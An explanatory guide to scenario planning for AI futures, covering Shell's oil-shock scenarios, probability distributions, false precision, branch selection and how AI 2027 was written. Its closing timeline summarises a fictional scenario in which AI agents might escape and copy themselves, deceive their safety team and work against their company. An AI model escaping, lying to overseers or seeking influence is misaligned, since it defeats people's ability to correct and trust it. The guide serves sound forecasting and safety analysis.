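# Scenario Planning for AI Futures: Building Branching, Dated Scenarios Without False Precision

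## What a scenario is, and how it differs from a forecast, a roadmap and a plan

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for an uncertain future by writing several accounts of how it might go and working out what one would do in each. US military analysts took it up in the 1950s, and large companies did so around 1970. Since about 2021, researchers have applied it to the arrival of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Their scenarios often include dates, sometimes down to the month, and some branch into alternative endings. Dates make a scenario easier to check and dispute, but they can also give readers the false impression that somebody knows when these events will happen.

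Writers on the future use "scenario", "forecast", "roadmap" and "plan" loosely. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) calls "scenario" a basic but contested concept, because some people use it for a picture of a future state and others for a course of events. The following meanings work well enough for writing that puts dates on AI developments.

- A **scenario** is an internally consistent account of one way the future could go, with the assumptions it rests on. The event or choice at which one story splits into two or more is a branch point.
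- A **forecast** is a statement of how likely an event is, or of when it will happen, that somebody can later check.
- A **roadmap** is a dated sequence of steps. Its writer may mean it as a prediction, a target or both, and often doesn't specify which.
- A **plan** is a set of actions that a particular person or organisation intends to carry out, with the people and money to do so.

The invented examples below show how a scenario, a forecast, a roadmap and a plan would each address the question of when AI will take over programming at the leading AI companies. Forecasters call this threshold the automated coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

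| Form | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | There is a 50% chance that a leading AI company has an automated coder by the end of 2030. | Across many such statements, the events happen far more or far less than half the time. |
| Scenario | Computing power keeps growing at its present rate. In 2028 one company's coding agents manage week-long tasks, in 2029 it stops hiring engineers, and in 2030 it would sooner lose its engineers than its agents. | The steps contradict each other, or the assumption about computing power fails. |
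| Roadmap | Day-long tasks in 2027, week-long tasks in 2028, an automated coder in 2030. | As a prediction, a missed step. As a target, a miss may only mean that the company tried less hard. |
| Plan | From January, four engineers with a budget of $2 million will move every coding agent onto an isolated network. | The engineers don't do it, or they do it and the agents get out anyway. |

A scenario may contain forecasts, and a plan may draw on several scenarios. But the engineers in the last row can isolate their agents without any view about 2030. Being able to plan without a forecast is a large part of why people who must act under uncertainty use scenarios.

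### Kahn, Wack and the oil shock

The planning use of scenarios began with Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, recounts how Kahn laid out alternative paths to nuclear war with the Soviet Union to show the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. Kahn used "scenario" in its theatrical sense of a plot synopsis and insisted that his plots were hypothetical. He went on to found the Hudson Institute, whose text *The Use of Scenarios* has the analyst follow events to "branching points dependent upon critical choices" and then explore the branches. Its best argument for the method is that writing a story forces the analyst to deal with details that an abstract discussion could skip. It also concedes that a scenario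 may be of little or no help with the possibilities it leaves out.

Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel were developing a similar practice in France at the same time as Kahn, but with more interest in what ought to happen, according to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history of scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell.

Shell made the method famous. In 1965 the company had introduced a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Pierre Wack, who directed the planning department's work on the business environment through the 1970s, described what replaced it in two magazine articles. In the first, *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that managers come to trust forecasts because they are usually about right while the world stays the same, but that forecasts fail at major shifts, when managers need them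 most.

Wack's team first took the obvious uncertainties, put different numbers on them and produced four scenarios. Each was internally consistent, but Shell's managers could do nothing with them. The team then studied the oil-producing countries one at a time, asking how much oil each had and how much extra income it could usefully spend. No country had both plenty of oil and plenty of use for more income, so the states with the largest reserves had the least reason to pump faster. Meanwhile, demand in America, Europe and Japan kept climbing. Wack concluded that a supply disruption was coming whatever else happened.

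In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. The first put the disruption in 1975, because oil prices were due to be renegotiated then, but the embargo came in the autumn of 1973. The second assumed that enough oil would somehow turn up, to show managers how much they had to believe for that to be true.

The 1972 scenarios got the mechanism right but put the date about two years too late. The team's 1973 scenarios dropped the date. Wack writes that they knew the disruption would happen but not how soon, and they ran simulations with the shock falling before, during and after an economic downturn. The claim that the disruption would happen at some point was still a confident forecast, although Shell's planners liked to say that they weren't forecasters. Its timing was too loose for anyone to prove it wrong.

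People disagree about how much the exercise helped Shell. By Wack's own account, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months after they saw them, and only the embargo convinced the remaining doubters. Wilkinson, a former member of Shell's scenario team, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran. They report "no solid examples" of Shell having anticipated developments better than other companies, and they call the story about the 1970s oil crises mythology. As insiders, they had every reason to find such examples, so their failure to do so carries weight. They do credit global scenarios with indirect benefits, such as leaders who are comfortable with ambiguity and adapt quickly in a crisis, which may well be right but is much harder to check.

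### Dated scenarios about AI

The AI scenarios that people argue about most are recent:

- **2021:** Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that he had meant to continue to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people) but ended at 2026.
- **2024:** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible if trends in computing power and algorithms continued.
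- **April 2025:** Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a detailed story of superhuman AI with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".
- **2025:** The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* gave policymakers five scenarios, which differ mainly in how fast AI advances and how few hands hold the most advanced systems.
- **July 2026:** The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and written by Kokotajlo's group, described how governments could delay superintelligence, AI smarter than people in every way, until 2040.

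Scenarios, forecasts, roadmaps and plans have different purposes, even though they look similar, and a test that is fair for one can be unfair for another. Börjeson and colleagues sort scenarios by the question the user wants answered.

A predictive scenario answers the question "What will happen?" and is judged against what then occurs. Kahn would have refused to call this a scenario, but Börjeson and colleagues include it because practitioners use the word that way. *AI 2027* is a predictive scenario because it gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", so readers are entitled to check which of its events happened, and when.

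An explorative scenario answers the question "What can happen?", and it can be useful even if the events it describes never occur. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, gives the Oxford version of this standard, that a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". Their method starts from the "ghost scenario", the future that managers take for granted but haven't written down. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners listed 15 such assumptions and built scenarios that challenged some of them. One scenario, about failing crops, led managers to consider climate change as a threat to their ingredients, when they had mostly thought about cutting emissions.

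Plausibility is a loose standard. Wilkinson and Kupers report that Wack at first accepted any scenario that logic couldn't rule out, but stopped because this let in too many. A set of explorative scenarios also has to cover the futures that matter to its users and be small enough for them to remember. The Centre for Future Generations scenarios are explorative.

The writer of a normative scenario starts from a future worth reaching or avoiding and works out what sequence of events could lead there. Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* gives world government and total arms control as examples, and accepts that such goals may be rather implausible. Low probability is therefore a weak objection to a normative scenario. It is better to ask whether the steps would produce the result, whether anyone is in a position to take them, and whether the result is worth having.

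*AI 2040* is mainly of this kind. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation and says it is not a prediction. Despite its subtitle, it is not yet a plan in the sense above, because the governments that would have to carry it out have not committed to it. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the phrase "wish list". But *AI 2040* also contains a predictive claim that superintelligence would have come in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. The dates 2030 and 2040 need different tests, because the recommended steps could be sensible or hopeless whether or not 2030 is far too early. Hybrids like this are common in practice, as van Notten (2003) observed in a typology of scenarios.

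Outside the AI debate, prediction can be a minor use of scenarios. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 computing papers and found five main uses for scenarios. These included learning what people need from a technology and anticipating its risks, but not predicting when it will arrive.

### Reading a date as a spread of probabilities

A forecaster who doesn't know when something will happen can still divide 100% among the possible dates. The result is a probability distribution. Suppose a forecaster does this for the automated coder, again with invented numbers:

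| Arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 13% | 39% |
| 2030 | 11% | 50% |
| 2031 to 2040 (4% each year) | 40% | 90% |
| After 2040, or never | 10% | 100% |

The **mode** is the most likely date, here 2028. The **median** is the date that the event is equally likely to come before or after, here the end of 2030. An **80% interval** is a range with an 80% chance of containing the date. It usually leaves a 10% chance on either side, which here gives a range from the start of 2028 to the end of 2040.

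All three are valid summaries of the same opinion, but they would make very different headlines. The mode is the least reliable. In this example it has an 84% chance of being wrong, including a 74% chance of being too early. Forecasts of new technology are often lopsided in this way, because an event can come decades later than expected but only a few years sooner.

*AI 2027* is named for the year that Kokotajlo and colleagues considered most likely (the mode), but their medians were somewhat later. They explained this in a note added in November 2025, more than seven months after publication, "to prevent misunderstandings".

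A **conditional probability** is the chance of one thing given another. Suppose 2028 ends and no company has an automated coder. The forecaster removes the 26% probability given to arrival by then and rescales the remaining 74%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is now 24/74, or about 32%, down from 50%. The median moves from the end of 2030 to the spring of 2034, though the forecaster has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet. A later median therefore doesn't always mean that someone has changed their mind about how AI works.

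Branches also need conditional probabilities. For example, a forecaster would estimate the chance of superintelligence by 2035 if governments agree to slow down, and the chance if they don't. Combining these into an overall chance requires an estimate of how likely the agreement is.

### False precision

False precision means stating or suggesting a date, number or sequence more exactly than the evidence allows. Dated scenarios are prone to three forms of it.

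The month given for an event in an AI storyline can't be a measurement, because estimates of when advanced AI will arrive are too unsteady. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, describes how much the estimates vary. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, it was 2116. Even with the definition fixed, changing how the question was framed could move the answer by ten to fifteen years. A storyline's writer may have chosen the month to put one event before another. Shell's planners similarly took their 1975 date from a diplomatic calendar, and the crisis came before the meeting.

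A forecast interval produced by a model usually leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. Wack reproduces a 1978 forecast of world oil demand by a large, well-respected oil company. The company gave a range, but by 1984 actual demand was far outside it. Shell later had the same trouble with a world energy model it built for its 2007 scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers list three events of the next few years that didn't fit the model: the financial crisis, the American shale-gas boom and Germany's faster turn to renewable energy after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. An interval should be called an 80% interval only if its author has widened it to allow for such failures.

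Each event a writer adds to a story makes the whole story less likely, or at best leaves it as likely as before, though readers may mistake the added detail for likelihood. This is because several events together can't be more probable than the least probable of them. Shell's planners called one of their 1972 scenarios "three miracles". The first miracle, in exploration, required every oil region to yield the reserves the scenario needed at the same time. Shell's staff gave each region a 30% chance of doing so. With only three regions, and independent chances in each, the probability that all would succeed is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%.

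Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, but readers tend to feel the opposite, because a story with names, months and motives is easier to picture than a bare claim. Scenario writers rely on that vividness. Wilkinson and Kupers say memorable phrases and evocative graphics helped give Shell's scenarios their force, and Kokotajlo and colleagues chose to be as concrete as possible while acknowledging that they were depicting "one of many possible futures". Leaving out probabilities doesn't prevent the mistake, because readers supply their own. Millett, who had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, found that executives who were supposed to treat all the scenarios equally came to favour the ones they found most interesting, which tended to reflect wishful thinking and company habits.

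## Choosing which uncertainties make the story branch

Each yes-or-no question that a scenario writer leaves open doubles the number of possible stories. Ten such questions give 1,024 stories, and few readers will remember more than about five. The writer therefore has to decide which uncertainties to branch on and which to settle by assumption.

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. List the uncertainties that could send the future in different directions.
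2. Rank them by how much they would change the decision at hand, and by how open they still are.
3. Choose the few that rank high on both counts.
4. Combine their possible outcomes and discard the combinations that make no sense.

The ranking needs a decision as well as a topic. Suppose an education ministry is considering a five-year contract with one American company for AI tutors. Its ranking might look like this:

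| Uncertainty | Effect on the decision | How open it is | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether free models catch up with the company's | Large: the ministry could overpay for years | Very open | Branch |
| Whether the US government restricts foreign access | Large: the tutors could stop working | Very open | Branch |
| How many pupils there will be | Large: it drives the cost | Nearly settled, since most of them are already alive | Same figure in every scenario |
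| Which company first claims to have built AGI | Small | Very open | Leave out |

Items like the last one tempt writers because they make good drama. An army or a bank would rank the same list differently, so no list of critical AI uncertainties suits every purpose.

The user's own choices shouldn't be branches either. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) leaves out any intervention by the British government so that departments can test their policies against each future. If a scenario already included a successful British AI policy, a minister couldn't use it to judge whether Britain needed that policy.

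The Centre for Future Generations began its 2025 scenario set with 25 parameters that could, for example, redirect billions in investment or reshape international agreements. It cut them to nine by looking for parameters that were as causally independent of one another as possible. It excluded parameters that mattered mainly through their effect on something else, as a global recession would by reducing AI companies' funding. It also excluded those that were mainly a result of something else, as job losses would be if AI could work without supervision.

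Each of the nine remaining uncertainties is a yes-or-no question with a definition. One is whether AI agents could speed up AI research and development at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on AI development. Thresholds like these help people agree later on whether something happened. But the 20 is not a finding, and a treaty with 19 members would have much the same effect.

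### Two axes, five scenarios and ten endings

The simplest way to combine uncertainties is a two-by-two matrix. The writer picks two, gives each two possible outcomes, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. The Centre for Future Generations introduces its scenarios with two such variables. The first is pace. Either AI-automated research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous general-purpose agents, or progress levels off and yields narrower products. The second is whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete.

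| | One dominant actor | Several competing actors |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | One developer has general-purpose agents that nobody else can match | Rivals automate their research at about the same time |
| **Gradual progress** | One supplier dominates a market for useful but limited tools | Many suppliers sell or give away similar tools |

The matrix has four cells, but the Centre has five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The Centre built them from its nine parameters, and the matrix is mainly a guide for readers. Diplomacy and Arms Race show why two axes weren't enough. In the Centre's projections for both, the computing power of the largest training run initially grows 3.25-fold a year, and AI research is automated at the same rate until 2027. Then a serious AI incident slows development in Diplomacy, while a state-backed training run speeds it up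 in Arms Race. A writer with only the two axes could easily have merged these scenarios and lost the distinction between governments holding back and racing.

Each of the five scenarios then splits into two endings. In Plateau, the split comes in 2027, when a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, the result disappoints and investors pull out, but cheap, useful tools keep spreading, slowly enough for most people to adapt. In the other, the run succeeds. Within months, a rival releases a comparable model that anyone can download, a group of researchers strips out its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. This second ending doesn't fit the name Plateau well, because it depends on a breakthrough.

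The two endings of Arms Race came instead from a disagreement. The Centre had first assumed that an escalating state-backed race would end in acute conflict, but some of the 20 outside experts it consulted thought a long, cautious stand-off was also possible, so the Centre kept both. When reviewers disagree and the two outcomes call for different policies, as they do here, it is good practice to give each outcome its own branch rather than average them into one that nobody expected.

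### Checking combinations in pairs

Morphological analysis can handle more than two uncertainties. The analyst lists several possible values for each one and checks the values against each other in pairs.

Checking parameter values in pairs is much faster than reading every complete combination, because an impossible pair rules out every combination that contains it. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations, which would take more than 18 years to read at one a minute without a break. But the parameters form only 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), each with 25 pairs of values (5 × 5). Those 1,125 checks would take about 19 hours at the same speed. One impossible pair of values rules out 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations.

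For the first version of its scenarios, in 2023, the Government Office for Science combined this method with workshops involving more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and defined two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Testing the outcomes against each other left 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. Because they didn't vote on likelihood, some of the rejected futures may be more probable than the chosen ones.

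The Centre for Future Generations had 512 combinations of its nine yes-or-no parameters and describes four kinds that it threw out:

- An escalating AI race between the US and China without automated AI research, because the Centre doubted that governments would treat AI as a security priority without it.
- Powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without large-scale misuse.
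- Neither automated AI research nor a reliable method of alignment (making AI systems share their developers' goals), because alignment matters less when AI is weaker.
- A developer at least a year ahead of all competitors, together with a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement.

Applied to all 512, these four rules would leave 210. The Centre then grouped what remained into about ten main stories.

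The first rule is a judgement about how governments behave, and a reader could reasonably reject it. The Centre adopted the second to keep the set of scenarios manageable and because it thought the misuse cases more useful for policy, though it says open models without mass misuse could well happen. That choice is legitimate, but a reader who sees only the finished scenarios may conclude that open models usually end badly.

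The last rule is the closest to a logical necessity. If an American company is a year ahead of everyone, America's lead over China can't be under a year. But under the Centre's definitions, the rule also excludes a world in which a Chinese company is a year ahead, because America's lead is then negative. This contradiction also takes three values to produce, which is why the Centre checked triplets as well as pairs.

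Coding the future in ones and zeros makes such slips easy. In the Centre's account, the code given for open models without misuse is the one for open models with failing safeguards, and the explanation of the last rule reverses the definition of a narrow lead. Writing out each deleted combination as a sentence would catch most of these errors.

Starting with a large number of combinations can also make a set of scenarios look more complete than it is. None of the 9,765,625 combinations covers an uncertainty that nobody put on the list.

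### Splitting the story at an event or a choice

Morphological analysis describes an end state but not how the world got there. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, lists this among the method's main limits. The writer of a dated story has to say when the branches separate, so they also need to look for events and decisions that could go either way and would change what follows.

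The Centre for Future Generations reused the same opening text for scenarios that began alike and separated them only when a distinctive event occurred. FrontierAI's training run is one such event, and the choice between racing and slowing down plays the same role in *AI 2027*. A shared opening makes it easy to see which difference produced the different endings.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, sets out eight futures for the world after AGI. Some of them differ in who develops AGI and who gains from it. In RAND's summary, AGI development in "The New '90s" is centralised and strengthens the United States while others trail behind. In "Cold War 2", it is decentralised and strengthens US rivals, especially China. "The Corked Bottle" is instead defined by an event, a large-scale AI malfunction that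 leads the world to halt AGI development.

RAND has also built exercises around single events. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which a simulated National Security Advisor takes participants through a crisis that is both an emergency and a sign that the world is on a particular path. This puts participants at the branch point, where they must work out what the crisis means.

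An event should create a branch only if its different outcomes lead to stories that remain different. If FrontierAI's failure only delayed the same agents by six months, the writer would have one scenario with an uncertain date. The event may also be just one example of its type. Many different accidents could lead governments to halt AGI development, so a planner who prepares for the exact malfunction in the story has read it too literally.

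### Axes that move together

A two-by-two matrix works best when knowing the outcome on one axis barely helps you predict the outcome on the other. Suppose fast and gradual progress are equally likely, and so are concentrated and dispersed control. If speed and control are independent, each corner has a 25% chance. But if fast progress brings concentration nine times out of ten, and gradual progress brings dispersion nine times out of ten, two of the corners have only a 5% chance each, even though all four take up the same space in the matrix.

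Keeping both axes is sometimes better, because a rare corner may be the one where a plan would fail. But the writer should at least know that the corner is rare and have a reason for keeping it.

The Government Office for Science's first set of scenarios treated job losses as part of adoption, so it conflated how widely people use AI with how many workers it replaces. The 2026 version separates the two and has six uncertainties in total. It still generally assumes that more capable AI will be used more. The Office admits that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could slow the spread of very capable AI, but none of its five scenarios covers that case, which a department planning for AI-driven unemployment would want to consider.

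Sometimes scenarios overlap too much to be alternatives. *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios*, a report for the G7 countries, has four: flat AI, US-led AI, multipolar AI and AGI. Flat AI and AGI describe what AI can do, while the other two describe who leads. AGI could be US-led or multipolar, so a reader can't tell whether a future with US-led AGI belongs under "US-led AI" or "AGI".

### The comfortable middle

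When scenarios differ only in speed, the middle one looks like a forecast and the others look like its error bars. People who have to agree on something will tend to settle on the middle one, leaving them with a single forecast that nobody defended. The German appliedAI Institute runs this risk by offering European decision-makers three perspectives that differ in the speed of AI progress over 36 months. The institute does say that these are projections of one driver and not full scenarios.

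The UK set also has three levels of AI capability, and its most pleasant scenario, Augmented Growth, is at the middle level. The Government Office for Science added it in 2026 to balance risks with opportunities. In this scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, people stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, another scenario at the same level, AI is about as capable, but it displaces a large proportion of office workers and most of the profits go abroad. A reader who wants the middle level of technology still has to ask what would lead to one outcome rather than the other.

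Abdelwahed and colleagues' software guards against comfortable stories more bluntly. The user enters the outcome the organisation already expects, and the program discards every story that ends there. This guarantees some surprise, but it goes too far for most planning, because the expected future may well happen and a good plan has to work in that case too.

### Branches that differ only in technology

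Official scenario sets often branch on the speed of technical progress and little else. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has two variants, and these also concern what the systems can do, with names such as "Forgetful AI", "Digital-Only AI" and "Superintelligence". The paper lists regulation, public opinion, economic conditions and geopolitical fragmentation as forces that could speed up or slow AI progress, but it doesn't use any of them to separate one scenario from another.

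That is a fair choice for a paper about capabilities, and it gives governments a common technical baseline. But using the four scenarios as a complete set would be a mistake. The education ministry above needed to know whether free models would catch up and whether it would keep its access to American ones, and each of the OECD's four futures leaves both questions open.

The slowest branch also shows how quickly a technical axis can become outdated. In the OECD's scenarios, which used evidence up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues thought it plausible that AI in 2030 would be about as capable as it was then. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science defined even the lowest capability outcome on its scale as substantially better than the systems available at the time. It argued that even if progress slowed sharply, developers could still find new ways to integrate existing models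 into products. This seems right about products, but the OECD's scenario concerned the most advanced systems themselves, which could in principle still stall. A planner who wants to cover a stall now has to start it from the higher level AI has since reached.

Politics often gets less attention than technology, even when everyone agrees it matters. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, says that people have studied AGI's effect on US-China competition less rigorously than how the technology itself will develop. The Centre for Future Generations includes that rivalry among its nine parameters but leaves out public opposition, because it thought opposition would matter mainly by making a halt in AI scaling or an international agreement more likely. It also sets a very high bar for a public backlash, which would require more than 70% of American, European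 and Chinese citizens to want AI progress shut down completely. A strike in one industry or a ban in one large country could change how companies use AI long before opposition reached that level.

### Letting society branch

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the most developed case against treating the public as passive. He mainly criticises two 2025 accounts, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, in which people gradually lose control of society to AI. He argues that in both accounts, each harm makes the next more likely and nobody organises to stop it.

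He describes several ways in which society could divert such a path:

- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and fear of AI could similarly produce laws or panics before the feared systems exist.
- **Mobilisation.** Workers who lose their jobs or autonomy may organise against AI, while people whose income depends on it organise in its defence.
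- **Lock-in.** An early decision can fix a path for decades, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did for the width of its railway tracks.
- **Different institutions.** The US, the EU and China regulate AI differently, so one technology could spread at several speeds.
- **Attachment and resistance.** Some people may bond with AI companions and campaign for them, while others feel controlled by AI and fight it.

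Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very powerful AI become strong enough to redirect AI. This can happen before any technical threshold, and it could prevent the threshold from being reached. He concludes that scenario writers should model AI futures as branching paths that combine social and technical change.

Jedlička's argument is a convincing reason to add branches, but a weaker guide to where they lead. His historical examples include the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers, who did the same in the 1830s, but he concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but they assume that AI-enhanced security forces would contain it, and a critic has to answer that claim. Jedlička also says that the timing of social upheavals is very hard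 to predict, and that he hasn't turned his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios.

One way to start is to ask, for each technical path, whether organised opposition to AI forms and, if it does, whether the government gives way or suppresses it. The answers give three social branches: no organised opposition, opposition that wins limits, and opposition that the state defeats. Combining these with fast and gradual progress makes six stories, still few enough to check by hand. For the education ministry, opposition that wins limits could mean parents and teachers forcing AI tutors out of schools that had already paid for them.

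### Testing whether the scenarios really differ

Scenarios with different names are not always real alternatives. Abdelwahed and colleagues propose a strict test that counts two scenarios as different only if they end differently on the drivers the analyst has chosen. Drivers are the factors the analyst uses to tell one future from another, such as whether a war has broken out.

Their program starts from a description of the present and a list of possible events, each with conditions that must hold before it can occur. It then searches every chain of events up to a set length. It drops stories that contradict themselves, don't affect the organisation's concerns, or have actors doing things without a reason, and keeps one story for each distinct ending. In a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise, the drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether war breaks out. In one surviving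 story, war breaks out, America resupplies an ally, and an oil embargo follows. The program rejects the version in which the cartel then splits, because a divided cartel couldn't keep up the embargo.

The researchers tried the program on conflict between six countries. The 15 pairs of countries allow 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations of who is at war with whom. Starting from January 2021 and allowing five events, the program produced eight stories, in which five of the pairs went to war at some point. Three wars broke out among the six countries in the following five years, and each appears at the end of one of the stories. In a similar test on shipping, the program's stories included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

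The results are promising but easy to overrate. Abdelwahed and colleagues already knew which wars had happened when they published them in October 2026, so hindsight may have influenced the choice of countries and events. They also haven't applied the method to AI, where it is much harder to list the possible events.

Scenario writers can apply the test without the software. They put the scenarios in rows and the chosen drivers in columns, and any two rows with the same entries count as the same scenario. The OECD's four scenarios all pass if the only column is AI capability, but all four rows are blank if the columns are access to American models and the price of free ones. The test ignores how a scenario reaches its end point. Two scenarios can end in the same place in 2032 and still call for different decisions in 2028, so a writer of dated scenarios should add a column for what the user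 would have to decide along the way.

Similar branches in several published scenario sets are also weaker confirmation than they seem, because the same people often work on more than one set. Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, was among the experts who commented on the Centre for Future Generations scenarios, and the Centre used *AI 2027*'s estimates of available computing power as an upper bound for its own. Hobbs and Docherty, the first two authors of the OECD paper, also contributed to the Centre's set, as did researchers from Convergence Analysis, which runs its own scenario programme. If these groups all overlook the same thing, comparing their scenarios won't reveal it.

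## Writing a dated storyline step by step

After choosing the branches, a writer has to fill them with events and dates. One way is to start from the present and keep asking what would most likely happen next, without choosing an ending in advance. The other is to choose the ending and work out what would have to happen first. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* the first way and have described the process in enough detail for others to copy it or avoid its mistakes.

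### From a blog post to a team project

Kokotajlo had already tried the method alone in *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he posted in August 2021. He wrote a short history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and continued year by year to 2026. He only had to imagine one more year at a time, though a mistake about 2022 would carry through to everything after it. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the post a lower-effort exercise that got many things wrong. But it anticipated AI models that reason in written steps, sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

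*AI 2027* took more people and more than a year. Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that he wrote a first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it all and did it again. The second pass makes sense because a writer who has reached the end knows which early details mattered.

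The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the main actors and decide what each would do. The project's format advances month by month. The announcement of one public session in Montréal, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, lists roles such as the US government, China, and the leadership and safety team of a leading AI company. These exercises help because an author working alone tends to make every actor do what suits the plot. They are much less useful for dates. The Montréal session started in January 2028, just after a company had built an AI that works like a remote employee, so if such an AI would actually take until 2035, the players could not have found that out.

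More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The team also published research supplements, which relate to the story in different ways:

- **Computing power.** Most of this work came early, and the team put the numbers straight into the story. Lifland says they could adjust these figures later without changing much else.
- **The AIs' goals.** The team didn't know what goals advanced AIs would have, so they wrote out several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. In the story, the AIs come to value things like knowledge and influence for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving this a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.
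- **Timelines and takeoff.** These supplements cover when AI takes over coding and how fast it improves after that. They came later and mostly explained reasoning that was already in the story, although the takeoff work did affect the spacing between milestones.

According to Lifland, the story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing, but that median had moved later by the time they published. They made few changes because shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The year they kept was still defensible as a mode, but it also reflected when they had started the draft.

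Other writers could reduce this problem by dating events in a draft relative to a reference event, such as "five months after AI takes over coding", and adding calendar dates last. Elections and construction projects would still need calendar dates from the start.

Finally, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last one, to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Lifland thinks the rewriting probably contributed a lot to the scenario's success. A critic quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* suspects that the rewriting also buried the safety argument under a techno-thriller about an arms race with China. Whether or not the critic is right, rewriting for style can change which parts of a forecast readers remember, so the forecasters should check both the facts and the emphasis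 afterwards.

### The story up to the branch point

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that starts out three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Its main Chinese competitor is DeepCent, also fictional. The last column below shows OpenBrain's rate of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods) as a multiple of its rate without AI help. At 1.5, the company makes a week and a half's worth of this progress each week.

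| Period | Main events | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents go on sale but are unreliable | |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the world's largest datacentres and trains Agent-1, which is very good at helping with AI research | |
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses Agent-1 in its own research and releases it | 1.5 |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalise its AI research around DeepCent | |
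| Late 2026 | A cheaper version of Agent-1 begins to take jobs | |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, partly because it might be able to escape and copy itself | 3 |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| April and May 2027 | The safety team can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying | |
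| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a smaller Agent-3 | |
| August 2027 | The White House concentrates on winning an arms race | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research | 50 |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 may be working against the company | |

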